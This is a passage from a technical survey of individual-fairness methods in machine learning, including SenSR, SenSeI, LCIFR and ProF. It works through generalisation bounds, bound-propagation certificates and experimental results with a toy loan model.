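One can read $\lambda$ as a penalty per unit of squared distance. For a fixed $\lambda$, each person moves independently to the point where the extra loss most exceeds the penalty for moving there. The unfair map sends each $x_i$ to this point. It can produce kinds of people who do not appear in the data, and it shows where the model does badly and by how much.

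An applicant with $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.6$ would repay, and Model A approves them with a score of 0.4. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 4$, the unfair map moves $x_1$ to −1, which adds no distance, and lowers $x_2$ to about 0.44, which adds a squared distance of 0.024. The score drops to −0.51, so Model A rejects the altered applicant, and the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.98.

SenSR repeats four steps:

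1. Draw a small batch of people from the training data.
2. For each of them, search for the point the unfair map would choose at the current price.
3. Raise the price if the average squared distance exceeds $\epsilon$, and lower it otherwise.
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the loss at the new points, keeping the original labels.

If the batch held only the applicant above, the penalty on distance would go up, because 0.024 exceeds 0.01. Ordinary training would increase $t$, since a larger weight on $x_1 = 0.5$ raises the score of someone who repays. SenSR instead reduces $t$, because $x_1$ is −1 at the altered point, where a larger $t$ lowers the score.

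### What the theorems guarantee

The developer computes the worst-case loss on a sample, possibly with an imperfect metric, but wants to know it for the true population $P_*$ under the correct metric. Write $V_n(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss of the model with weights $\theta$ on the sample, and $V_*(\theta)$ for its counterpart in the population. The theory is about the largest difference between them over all models the developer might train:

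$$\delta_n = \sup_\theta |V_*(\theta) - V_n(\theta)|.$$

Proposition 3.1 states that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\delta_n \le \frac{48LD^2}{\sqrt{n\epsilon}} + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}} + \frac{48\,\mathfrak{C}}{\sqrt n} + \frac{LD^2\delta_c}{\sqrt\epsilon}.$$

$\mathfrak{C}$ measures how varied the candidate models are, $D$ is the largest fair distance between two people, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. $L$ limits how much the loss can change per unit of fair distance, and the error in the cost function is at most $\delta_c D^2$.

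Proposition 3.2 concerns the result of training. Suppose some candidate model has a worst-case population loss of at most $\delta^*$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise $V_n$. Then

$$V_*(\hat\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{P_*}[\ell(Z,\hat\theta)] \le \delta^* + 2\delta_n.$$

The left side is the gap between the worst-case loss and the ordinary loss, which Yurochkin and colleagues use to measure individual unfairness. The guarantee can be weak even with unlimited data because $\delta^*$ bounds a loss, not a gap. Suppose the developer can choose only $t$ in the loan model. The best choice is $t = 0$, with a worst-case loss of 0.57 at $\epsilon = 0.01$. Training on unlimited data would select $t = 0$ and achieve a gap of 0.08, but the proposition guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.57, about twice the gap of Model A.

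Proposition 3.3 supplies what the paper calls a "certificate of individual fairness". This is the gap measured on the sample, which lies within $2\delta_n$ of the population gap for every candidate model at once:

$$\Big|\big(V_n(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\ell(Z,\theta)]\big) - \big(V_*(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{P_*}[\ell(Z,\theta)]\big)\Big| \le 2\delta_n.$$

Like an audit, this certificate relies on a sample and can fail with probability $\alpha$. But because the bound covers all candidate models, the developer can compute the gap on the training data, whereas an audit of a finished model normally needs fresh data.

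### How large the bound is

The bound is useful only if $\delta_n$ is small compared with the gaps one wants to detect. Consider the term $48LD^2/\sqrt{n\epsilon}$ with $L = D = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 30{,}000$:

$$\frac{48}{\sqrt{30{,}000 \times 0.01}} \approx 2.8.$$

The certificate doubles this to 5.5, but the lender already knows that Model A's loss is at most 1.62 for any applicant, so the guarantee is weaker than what the lender already has. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 92 million people. In their Adult experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues used a budget of 0.001 and about 36,000 training examples, which gives about 8 with the same $L$ and $D$.

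Ordinary sampling error contributes little to the bound. With $M = 1$ and 95% confidence, the term containing $M$ is only 0.008. The term evaluated above is large because the proof has to cover every $\lambda$ from zero to $L/\sqrt\epsilon$ and uses generous constants.

Setting $L = 1$ is also optimistic. The theorem assumes that two people at distance zero have the same loss. If the metric ignores $x_1$, any model with $t \neq 0$ breaks this assumption, and no finite $L$ exists. If the metric instead gives $x_1$ a small weight of 0.01, Model A has $L \approx 32$, and the term rises to about 89.

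The proof can be repaired because it uses $L$ only to show that the Lagrange multiplier is at most $L/\sqrt\epsilon$. Since the loss never exceeds $M$, the multiplier is also at most $M/\epsilon$. Using this bound instead allows free movement along $x_1$, but with $M = D = 1$ the term becomes about 28.

The sample gap's real error may be far smaller than 2.8 or 28, because these numbers are worst-case bounds. The theorem still shows that, with an accurate metric, quadrupling the sample halves the bound, however many features the data have. A cruder argument would make the budget large enough for the ball around the sample to contain the true population. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) explains that the required radius shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ for data with $d$ features. With ten features, halving the radius takes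 about a thousand times as much data.

An error in the metric adds the term $L\delta_c D^2/\sqrt\epsilon$ to the theorem's bound, and this term does not shrink as the training sample grows. Tilting the ignored direction in the loan model by 5 degrees gives $\delta_c \approx 0.087$, which adds 0.87 to the bound at $L = D = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The bound keeps its overall rate only if $\delta_c$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. Under the estimation result of Mukherjee and colleagues, the sample used to learn the metric must then grow in proportion to $n$, provided their permanent error term is zero. This is a much weaker requirement than the $n^2$ in the corresponding result for audits.

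Newer theory has improved the form of such bounds more than their usefulness here. Le and Malick prove that the robust loss on the sample is at least as large as the ordinary loss in the population, with no error term, once the budget exceeds a multiple of $1/\sqrt n$. But if every problem-dependent constant in their theorem is 1, the result holds at 95% confidence only for sample sizes above 2.6 million. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) derives a bound that does not depend on the budget, so it doesn't grow without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Neither result covers a metric that ignores $x_1$, because both assume a positive transport cost between any two different points, or at least between points more than a fixed distance apart.

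### Averages and inexact searches

Even a tight bound would not protect every individual. Model B's average rise of 0.008 comes from small increases spread over many applicants. Another model could have the same average if 1% of applicants faced a rise of 0.8 and the rest faced none. Distributionally robust fairness does not distinguish between the two models if their worst-case losses match.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proves that the Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues is equivalent to a stability requirement on every population consisting of a single point. SenSR instead imposes its requirement around one population, the training sample, where thousands of good results can hide a bad result for one person.

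The theorems also assume an exact maximum over $x$. This is easy to find in the loan model, but a neural network's loss can have many local peaks. SenSR first searches within the sensitive subspace, where movement carries no penalty, and then takes gradient steps in all directions, 10 in the sentiment experiment and 40 on Adult. If the search misses the worst point, the measured gap is too small and the model looks fairer than it is. Proposition 3.2 has a related problem because it assumes that training finds the best possible weights.

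Birrell and Shen allow for imperfect training by adding an explicit error term to their guarantee. That error still has to be bounded, and a gradient search alone does not bound it.

One alternative is to bound the maximum from above. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, notes that common estimates based on the gradient of the loss are accurate only for vanishingly small budgets and are not upper bounds. Chu's method finds the largest increase in loss that any person in the sample can suffer within a given distance, plots this increase against the squared distance, and takes the lowest concave curve on or above the plot. The height of this curve at the budget is an upper bound on the average increase in loss.

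The method needs neither a Lipschitz loss nor a true metric, so it can handle free movement along $x_1$. For Model A at $\epsilon = 0.01$ it gives about 0.52, while the actual rise is 0.27. For a neural network, computing the largest increase is again a hard maximisation, and Chu replaces it with a looser quantity that can be calculated layer by layer. This avoids the underestimate that an incomplete search can produce, but the result still describes only the sample.

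### What SenSR achieved in experiments

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In the sentiment task from the previous section, SenSR with directions learned from baby names cut the gap between African-American and Caucasian names from 7.01 to 0.30, while accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%.

Two comparisons help explain the improvement. Similar robust training that used Euclidean distance left a race gap of 3.88, so robustness alone wasn't enough. Deleting the sensitive directions from the word embeddings before ordinary training left a gap of 1.00. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which directions to ignore, and training against the unfair map removed much of the remaining gap.

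On Adult, the fairness gains involved a larger trade-off. Spouse consistency is the share of people whose prediction stays the same when "husband" becomes "wife" or the reverse.

| Training method on Adult | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.9% | .848 | .865 |
| Sensitive directions deleted | 82.7% | .868 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | .807 | .841 |
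| SenSR | 78.9% | .934 | .984 |

The metric was built from gender and race and did not use the husband and wife features directly, so the rise from .848 to .934 is evidence that the training generalised beyond the attributes it targeted. The training also lowered balanced accuracy by four points. Adversarial debiasing, which aims at group fairness, narrowed the gaps between men and women but reduced both kinds of individual consistency.

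These consistency scores measure specific swaps that the researchers chose, while the certificate concerns the rise in average loss over all nearby populations. The scores show that SenSR changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction, but they don't tighten the bound.

### Comparing outputs instead of losses

SenSR's guarantee mixes fairness with accuracy, because the loss depends on the true label. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, separate the two. Their measure of unfairness is the largest average difference in outputs when people move by at most $\epsilon$ on average:

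$$R(h) = \sup_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[d_y(h(X),h(X'))\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[d_x(X,X')\big]\le\epsilon,$$

where $X$ follows the true population and $X'$ is the altered person. SenSeI, short for sensitive set invariance, minimises the ordinary loss plus $\rho R(h)$, so the developer can trade accuracy against fairness by changing $\rho$. A model that gives everyone the same output has $R(h) = 0$, however inaccurate it is.

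The new measure also gives a limited guarantee about individuals. If $R(h)\le\delta$, then at most a fraction $\delta/\tau$ of people have someone within distance $\epsilon$ whose output differs from theirs by $\tau$ or more. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\tau = 0.1$, for example, up to 20% of people could still face a difference of 0.1 or more, and the guarantee doesn't identify which people they are.

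The statistical bound no longer needs a Lipschitz assumption, so it allows a metric with free directions. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the sample value $\hat R(h)$ satisfies, for all candidate models at once,

$$|\hat R(h) - R(h)| \le \frac{48\big(J + D_x D_y/\epsilon\big)}{\sqrt n} + D_y\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $J$ measures the variety of the models and $D_x$ and $D_y$ are the largest distances between inputs and between outputs. The budget here is a plain distance, so $\epsilon = 0.1$ corresponds to SenSR's squared budget of 0.01. With $D_x = D_y = 1$ and $n = 30{,}000$, the term containing $\epsilon$ is again 2.8. Output differences cannot exceed $D_y = 1$ in this case, so the bound says nothing.

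In practice SenSeI performed about as well as SenSR. Yurochkin and Sun trained classifiers to detect toxic comments and measured how often a prediction stayed the same across 50 replacements of an identity term. The share was 62.1% for ordinary training, 72.9% for SenSR and 77.3% for SenSeI, with a reported uncertainty of more than four points for both SenSR and SenSeI. A simpler method that penalised differences under randomly chosen replacements reached 76.3%. Balanced accuracy fell from 80.7% with ordinary training to 79.4% with SenSR and 79.1% with SenSeI.

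On predicting occupations from short biographies, SenSeI raised consistency under swapped pronouns from 94.2% to 97.7% without losing accuracy, and SenSR reached 97.6%. On Adult, SenSeI's spouse consistency (94.5%) was slightly higher than SenSR's, but its gender and race consistency (96.3%) was lower, and its balanced accuracy was only 76.8%.

### Searching only among people in the data

SenSR and SenSeI follow gradients, so they don't suit decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, are popular for tables of personal data. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) adapts the approach to them by letting each person move only to the features of someone else in the training set. Finding the worst population then becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly for any model. For large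 datasets, the paper uses a faster approximate method.

This removes the problem of local peaks, but the search can no longer find mistreatment of kinds of people who do not appear in the training data. The guarantee therefore assumes that the data cover the whole input space, and its error shrinks only as $n^{-1/(2d)}$. With $d = 10$, halving the error takes about a million times as much data. Vargo and colleagues note that the relevant dimension $d$ can be smaller than the number of features, because the metric confines the search to a few directions.

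The results depended on the dataset. On German credit data, consistency under changes of marital status and gender rose from .920 to .974, while balanced accuracy fell from .723 to .715. On Adult, balanced accuracy fell from .844 to .815. Gender and race consistency rose from .913 to .957, but spouse consistency hardly changed, from .942 to .944. On the spouse measure, ordinary boosted trees were already more consistent than SenSR's network, so the choice of model mattered more than fair training.

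### Adding a causal model

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) later extended this approach by changing what counts as a nearby person. It uses equations that describe how features cause one another. If gender affects education and education affects income, changing a person's gender also changes their education and income. The metric sets the distance between the person and this altered version to zero.

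For linear causal equations and certain losses, including the logistic loss with a linear score, Ehyaei and colleagues replace the search with a formula. In the loan model, where the features are independent, it becomes

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1}\ell\Big]}_{\text{free movement}} + \underbrace{2\epsilon}_{\text{paid movement}},$$

if $x_2$ can take any value and $\epsilon$ limits the average distance instead of its square. The 2 is the weight on $x_2$. The formula separates the effect of the sensitive feature from the effect of ordinary changes, which a single worst-case number mixes together. It also avoids the inexact maximisation, though only for these simple models. For nonlinear equations, the paper gives a first-order approximation.

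The paper notes that free directions violate an assumption behind many earlier theorems, and it proves new versions of the duality and sample-size results. The constants are no smaller. In its bound for squared distances, the budget-dependent term is 5.5 under the same settings as before, which is exactly twice SenSR's 2.8 before rounding, because the new bound is on the excess worst-case loss after training, which corresponds to $2\delta_n$.

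They tested the method on Adult, COMPAS and simulated data with 100 random seeds. They measured the share of people for whom a similar person received a different decision, which is closer to individual treatment than an average loss is. The causal method had the lowest share in every setting but was slightly less accurate than ordinary training. The equations came from fitting a linear model to the data, so the result depends on whether that model describes the real causes.

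## Proofs about everyone similar to a given person

SenSR's search can miss the similar person for whom the model does worst, and its guarantee concerns an average. A local certificate covers only one person, but it proves that everyone similar to that person gets the same decision. The set of similar people is usually infinite, so a verifier can't test them one at a time. Instead, bound propagation works through the network layer by layer to compute intervals guaranteed to contain its outputs for the whole set.

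### Bound propagation on a small network

The tiny network from the first section, which Ma and colleagues use to illustrate loose bounds, is simple enough to check by hand. Its output is

$$y = 1 - 0.1\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + 6x_2) - 0.1\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 6x_2),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network approves a person when $y \ge 0$. In this example, $x_1$ is a sensitive attribute that ranges from 0 to 8, and $x_2$ is an ordinary feature that may differ by up to 1. The network approves someone at $(4, 0)$ with $y = 0.2$, and the people similar to them fill the box with $x_1$ in $[0, 8]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 1]$.

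Bound propagation takes three steps:

1. Each of the two sums inside the ReLUs lies between $0 - 6 = -6$ and $8 + 6 = 14$.
2. After the ReLU, each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 14.
3. The output is lowest when both neurons equal 14, which gives $1 - 1.4 - 1.4 = -1.8$, and highest when both are 0, which gives 1.

The general rule for the lower end of a neuron with weights $W_i$ and bias $b$ is

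$$\underline{h} = b + \sum_i \big(\max(0, W_i)\,\underline{z}_i + \min(0, W_i)\,\overline{z}_i\big),$$

where $\underline{z}_i$ and $\overline{z}_i$ are the ends of its $i$-th input's interval. Positive weights multiply the lowest input and negative weights the highest. The upper end uses the opposite choice.

The interval $[-1.8, 1]$ includes zero, so it does not prove that the network is fair. No proof is possible here, because the exact range is $[-0.6, 1]$ and the network rejects the similar person at $(8, 1)$. If the constant 1 were 1.7, the exact range would be $[0.1, 1.7]$ and the network would approve everybody in the set. But the interval would be $[-1.1, 1.7]$, which still includes zero, so the network's fairness would remain unproved. The interval is wider than the exact range because the first neuron reaches 14 only at $x_2 = 1$ and the second only at $x_2 = -1$, but the interval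 calculation ignores that both depend on the same $x_2$.

Symbolic bounds preserve this dependence by expressing each neuron's limits as linear formulas in the inputs. For a sum $z$ between −6 and 14, ReLU$(z)$ is at most $0.7z + 4.2$. Adding the two upper limits cancels $x_2$ and leaves $1.4x_1 + 8.4$, which is at most 19.6. The output is then at least $1.7 - 1.96 = -0.26$, which is much closer to the true minimum but still too low for a proof.

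An exact method splits the problem into cases. If both sums are positive, the output is $1.7 - 0.2x_1$, which is at least 0.1. If only one sum is positive, the output is at least 0.5, and if neither is, the output is 1.7. This completes the proof. However, $n$ undecided neurons can produce $2^n$ cases. Exact verifiers often encode the cases as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers skip many cases, but their running time can still grow exponentially with $n$.

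*FairProof* (2024) also uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each of finitely many regions. It combines its certificates with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a company show that a certificate is correct without revealing the network.

### The loan model and the shape of the similar set

In the loan model, the calculation takes one step because the score is a single weighted sum. Intervals are exact for such a sum when its inputs vary independently, so they give the same score ranges as the first section for an applicant at $x_2 = 0.6$. The proof succeeds for Model B. It fails for Model A because that model does treat similar applicants differently, not because the bound is loose.

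If $x_2$ may also vary by 0.01, Model B's interval widens from $[0.18, 0.22]$ to $[0.16, 0.24]$ and the proof still succeeds. This extra tolerance lowers the share of applicants certified from 98% to 96% for Model B and from 60% to 58% for Model A.

But whether a proof succeeds can also depend on how a network computes its score. Suppose Model B first computes $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = x_1 - x_2$, and then $1.01u - 0.99v - 1$, which is algebraically the same score. At $x_2 = 0.6$, $u$ lies in $[-0.4, 1.6]$ and $v$ in $[-1.6, 0.4]$, so the interval for the score is $[-1.8, 2.2]$. This is a hundred times as wide as the true range, and the proof fails.

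A learned metric creates another source of looseness, because the people within a given distance of someone usually form an ellipsoid, which Wicker and colleagues enclose in a box. If the distance is $\sqrt{(x - x')^\top S^{-1}(x - x')}$ and the threshold is $\delta$, feature $i$ can differ by at most $\delta\sqrt{S_{ii}}$. Propagating the box through the network takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions, so a lender could do it while an applicant waits.

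The box can include people who are not similar to the given person. Suppose a metric counts an applicant as similar to the one at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0.6$ only if $x_2 = 0.6 - 0.1x_1$. Model B's scores on this line run from 0.02 to 0.38, so it approves everybody on it. The enclosing box also contains the applicant at $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = 0.5$, who is not on the line and scores −0.02, so the proof fails.

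### Training on the bounds

A developer can train a network so that such proofs succeed more often. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the standard approach for image classifiers that must withstand small changes to a picture. (IBP stands for interval bound propagation.) It minimises a mixture of two losses:

$$\kappa\,\ell_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-\kappa)\,\ell_{\text{verified}}.$$

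The verified loss is the loss at the worst output that the bounds allow, so it is at least as large as the true worst loss. Training usually starts with $\kappa = 1$ and gradually lowers it. For fairness, the set of similar people replaces the slightly altered pictures.

The loan model shows how the verified loss changes which parameters training selects. The example uses the logistic loss from the previous section and the applicant at $x_1 = 0.5$, $x_2 = 0.6$, who would repay.

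| Lending rule | Ordinary loss | Verified loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Model B, computed through $u$ and $v$ | 0.59 | 1.95 |

Model A, which gives this applicant a higher score for a high $x_1$, has the lower ordinary loss. Model B has the lower mixed loss when $\kappa$ is below about 0.70. The two versions of Model B make identical decisions, but the second has a far larger verified loss, so training also pushes the network towards weights that reduce the verified loss without changing any decisions.

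The verified loss can overestimate the true worst loss, while a search like SenSR's can underestimate it. Kaulen and colleagues report that the strongest recent methods for images combine verification with search.

### Why provable networks tend to be less accurate

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains the loss of accuracy using networks without ReLUs. If a network has two layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and its inputs vary by $r$ in either direction, the exact output varies by $|W_2 W_1|\,r$, while the interval calculation gives $|W_2|\,|W_1|\,r$, where the bars replace each entry with its absolute value. The paper calls the ratio of the exact variation to the interval one "tightness", and a tightness of 1 means the intervals are exact.

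In the two-layer version of Model B, $x_1$ affects the score through $u$ with weight 1.01 and through $v$ with weight −0.99. The exact effect is 0.02, but the intervals add the absolute values, which gives 2, so the tightness is 0.01. The intervals are exact only if, for each input and output, the products of weights along all paths have the same sign.

That condition is severely restrictive. Among networks with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs whose weights are all nonzero, it leaves only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the combined matrix free, or 19 out of 100 when $d = 10$. Training on interval bounds pushes networks towards this condition and so limits the patterns they can represent. In experiments with ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues found that this training greatly increased tightness but reduced accuracy. They also note that a network can be robust without high tightness, so some of the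 accuracy is lost only to make the proof easier.

Surprisingly, loose intervals usually give better results in training than tighter bounds. Mao and colleagues explain this by citing earlier work, which found that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. The drop in accuracy is probably avoidable in principle. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) cites a theorem that networks with provable interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but current training methods don't find such networks.

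Certified training greatly reduces accuracy on images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Kaulen and colleagues obtained networks that classify about 80% of pictures correctly, and provably still classify about 64% correctly when every pixel may change by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. At 8 levels, the figures are about 55% and 35%, and progress there has almost stalled. These results are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of tuning settings on the test set, and they got worse results when they tuned on separate data. Tables of personal data have far fewer features than photographs, and the fairness methods below usually lose only a few points of accuracy.

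### An encoder with a proven radius

Ruoss and colleagues designed LCIFR (learning certified individually fair representations) for cases where one organisation, the data producer, holds the data and another, the data consumer, builds the classifier. A regulator writes the similarity rule as a logical formula. The data producer trains an encoder $f$, a network that turns each person $x$ into a list of numbers $z = f(x)$. The data consumer then trains a classifier $h$ on these lists.

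The producer tries to satisfy

$$x' \text{ similar to } x \implies \lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert_\infty \le \delta,$$

which means that no number in the list may differ by more than $\delta$. Training alternates between searching for a similar person who breaks the condition and adjusting the encoder to bring the two people closer. It also includes a prediction task, so that the encoder keeps useful information. A factor $\gamma$ sets the weight of fairness against prediction.

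This search, like SenSR's, proves nothing. The proof comes after training, when a mixed-integer program computes the exact radius for each person:

$$\epsilon = \max_{x' \text{ similar to } x} \lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert_\infty.$$

The producer sends $z$ and $\epsilon$ to the consumer, who has to prove that $h$ gives the same decision everywhere in the box of radius $\epsilon$ around $z$. For a classifier that approves when $w \cdot z + b \ge 0$, the proof succeeds if $|w \cdot z + b| > \epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$. Everyone similar to $x$ lies in the box, so if the proof succeeds, they all get the same decision.

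The consumer doesn't need the original features, the encoder or the similarity rule, because $\epsilon$ already accounts for them. Since $\epsilon$ limits the distance between similar people no matter what the consumer does with $z$, the producer doesn't need the classifier.

Split this way, Model B has a producer that publishes $z = x_2 + 0.01x_1$ and a consumer that approves when $2z - 1 \ge 0$. An applicant at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0.6$ has $z = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The proof succeeds because $2z - 1 = 0.2$ exceeds $2\epsilon = 0.02$. For Model A, $z = x_2 + 0.2x_1$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, so the proof fails for the same applicant because 0.2 is less than $2\epsilon = 0.4$.

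This separation makes the proof more conservative. Under Model B, an applicant at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0.6$ has $z = 0.61$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, so the consumer must check values from 0.59 to 0.63, although no similar person has a value above 0.61. The consumer must also trust the producer's radius, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the approach fails if the producer is dishonest.

The LCIFR experiments used six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, Crime (violent crime rates in US communities), Health (insurance claims) and Law School (bar exam results). The encoders were small, with at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and the classifier was a logistic regression.

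The table shows results for the mixed version of similarity, in which certain categorical attributes may change freely and each numerical feature may change by up to 0.3 standard deviations, or about four years of age in Adult. Each entry gives the result for the same kind of model without the fairness term, followed by the result for LCIFR.

| Dataset | Certified (%) | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
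|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5 → 97.6 | 83.3 → 81.3 | 74.7 → 70.8 |
| COMPAS | 30.9 → 75.6 | 65.6 → 63.7 | 64.9 → 62.5 |
| Crime | 6.2 → 63.3 | 84.4 → 81.5 | 84.4 → 81.7 |
| German credit | 68.0 → 95.5 | 76.0 → 70.0 | 69.2 → 49.8 |
| Health | 24.7 → 97.3 | 80.7 → 80.7 | 77.2 → 76.5 |
| Law School | 11.6 → 28.9 | 84.4 → 84.5 | 76.1 → 75.5 |

The "72.6%" increase that Ruoss and colleagues highlight is a gain of 72.6 percentage points on Health, with almost no loss of accuracy. The German credit result is much weaker than its certified rate suggests. A balanced accuracy of 49.8% is no better than guessing, and a lender who called every applicant a good risk would be right 71% of the time. A classifier that doesn't distinguish between applicants is easy to certify. Ruoss and colleagues saw the same thing on Crime, where the classifier began to predict the majority class for everyone when they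 raised $\gamma$ above 10.

When only categorical attributes such as gender or race could change, LCIFR certified everyone in the test sets of Adult, COMPAS, Crime and German credit, and 99.8% in Health. Deleting those attributes would have achieved 100% on all five. On Law School, the certified rate rose only from 25.6% to 51.1%, which Ruoss and colleagues attribute to a low $\gamma$ of 0.1. Zhang and Sun later report the same two percentages as fairness observed in tests. LCIFR is therefore most useful for the mixed version, which deleting attributes can't guarantee.

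The consumer can also raise the certified share by training the classifier to withstand small changes in $z$. With a small neural network on Health, this raised the share from 34% to 70.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. With logistic regression, it added at most about seven points to the certified share.

A consumer can also reuse the encoder for new tasks. Ruoss and colleagues trained an encoder on Health to keep enough information to reconstruct the original features, then trained classifiers for five medical conditions that the encoder had not been trained to predict. They certified 86.1% to 98.4% of people, depending on the condition.

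Exact proofs took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person on average, depending on the dataset. For an encoder with 200 hidden neurons, the average rose to 31.9 seconds, and the exact method certified 92.6% of people in the Adult dataset. A looser linear method, which can fail to certify people who qualify, still certified 91.4%, at 1.13 seconds each. For much larger networks, randomised smoothing replaces these calculations with random sampling.

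### Repairing a trained network

ProF, the method of Ma and colleagues, starts with an already trained network. It selects a repair set of 100 people from the training data and changes the network until the network provably treats each of them the same as everyone similar to them.

ProF first adjusts all layers except the last. For each person in the repair set, it computes an interval for every number that enters the last layer, then uses gradient descent to shrink these intervals relative to their original width. An ordinary prediction loss on up to 500 training examples limits the damage to accuracy. Narrower intervals make unequal treatment less likely but don't rule it out.

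The proof comes from the last layer, where a mixed-integer program finds the smallest change in weights that makes the outputs for each person's similar set either all at or above zero or all below it. A yes-or-no variable for each person selects the side, so the program needs 100 of these variables however large the network is. A solution always exists, because a last layer with zero weights gives everyone the same answer. Minimising the change helps the repair avoid this useless solution.

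Tighter bounds allow a smaller repair. In the tiny network above, with its original constant of 1, both output weights are −0.1 and the repair must raise the lowest output to zero. The table shows the smallest repair under each kind of bound, leaving out ProF's first stage.

| Bounds on the hidden neurons | Largest sum of the two neurons | Repaired weights | Total change in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
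| Intervals | 28 | −0.036 | 0.129 |
| Symbolic | 19.6 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| Exact | 16 | −0.0625 | 0.075 |

ProF uses symbolic bounds. In the experiments, this led to smaller changes and more accurate networks than intervals did.

The proof covers only the 100 people in the repair set and those similar to them. Ma and colleagues measured how far the improvement extended to others on nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. The table shows the average share of people for whom a similar person gets a different decision.

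| People | Before repair | After repair | Status of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair set | 9.22% | 0% | Proved |
| Full datasets | 10.56% | 0.43% | Measured |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% | Measured |

The headline improvements of 95.93% "on full datasets" and 93.16% "on the entire input space" come from the last two rows. The full datasets include the repair set, which makes up a tenth of the German credit data. The "entire input space" figure was measured on the random sample of 100,000 inputs.

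Those measurements also disprove global fairness for several of the repaired networks, because a single case of unfair treatment is enough to break the property. Ma and colleagues still found such cases among the random inputs in five of the nine combinations. They found none in the other four, which is strong statistical evidence, at 95% confidence, that the true share of unfair cases is below 0.003%, but it doesn't prove global fairness.

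Some results were also weaker than the averages. For race in the Adult dataset, 1.48% of people, or about 720, remained subject to unfair treatment after the repair, compared with 0.64% under a competing method that offers no guarantee. One search program designed to find unfair cases still found 74% as many in the repaired network as in the original.

The repair lowered accuracy by 2.27 points on average and took about 18 seconds. ProF's guarantee also held on the repair set when several sensitive attributes could change together, and when an ordinary feature such as weekly working hours could differ slightly. With several sensitive attributes, the measured share of unfair treatment in the full datasets fell from 26.26% to 1.85%.

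### People and chains outside the proof

A certified rate describes only the people the verifier checked. LCIFR's 95.5% on German credit means that 191 of the 200 people in the test set have certificates. Each certificate is a proof, but applying the rate to future applicants is statistical inference. If those applicants come from the same population as the test set, a 95% confidence interval for their certified rate runs from about 92% to 98%.

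Covering future applicants in advance takes a global verifier, such as the one in Khedr and Shoukry's *CertiFair* (2022).

A chain of similar people can also include someone the certificate doesn't cover. Suppose two applicants are similar if their $x_2$ values differ by at most 0.01, whatever their $x_1$ values. An applicant at $x_2 = 0.53$ then has a certificate under Model B, because the model approves everyone with $x_2$ between 0.52 and 0.54. This applicant is similar to someone at 0.52, who is similar to someone at 0.51, who is similar to someone at 0.50. Of these three people, the certificate covers only the one at 0.52, and Model B rejects the one at 0.50 if their $x_1 = -1$.

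Certifying every possible applicant would not solve this problem. The applicants at both ends of every link would then get the same decision, and so would everyone from $x_2 = 0$ to $x_2 = 1$. Any useful lending rule must therefore leave some applicants near the cut-off without a certificate.

A tolerance on scores avoids this by letting scores change gradually. If similar people's scores may differ by up to $\delta$, the two ends of a chain with $k$ links may differ by up to $k\delta$. That is reasonable when the links reflect differences in ability to repay, but small differences in a proxy such as postcode can add up in the same way.

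## Proofs over all inputs or all nearby populations

The chain of similar applicants in the loan model illustrates a general limit on guarantees about all inputs. If the similarity rule allows small differences in ordinary features and the input space is connected, only a constant classifier gives every similar pair the same decision.

### Why only a constant classifier passes everywhere

Suppose a classifier approves $x$ and rejects $z$, and that every point on the straight line between them is a possible input. Mark the points

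$$p_k = x + \tfrac{k}{N}(z - x), \quad k = 0, 1, \dots, N,$$

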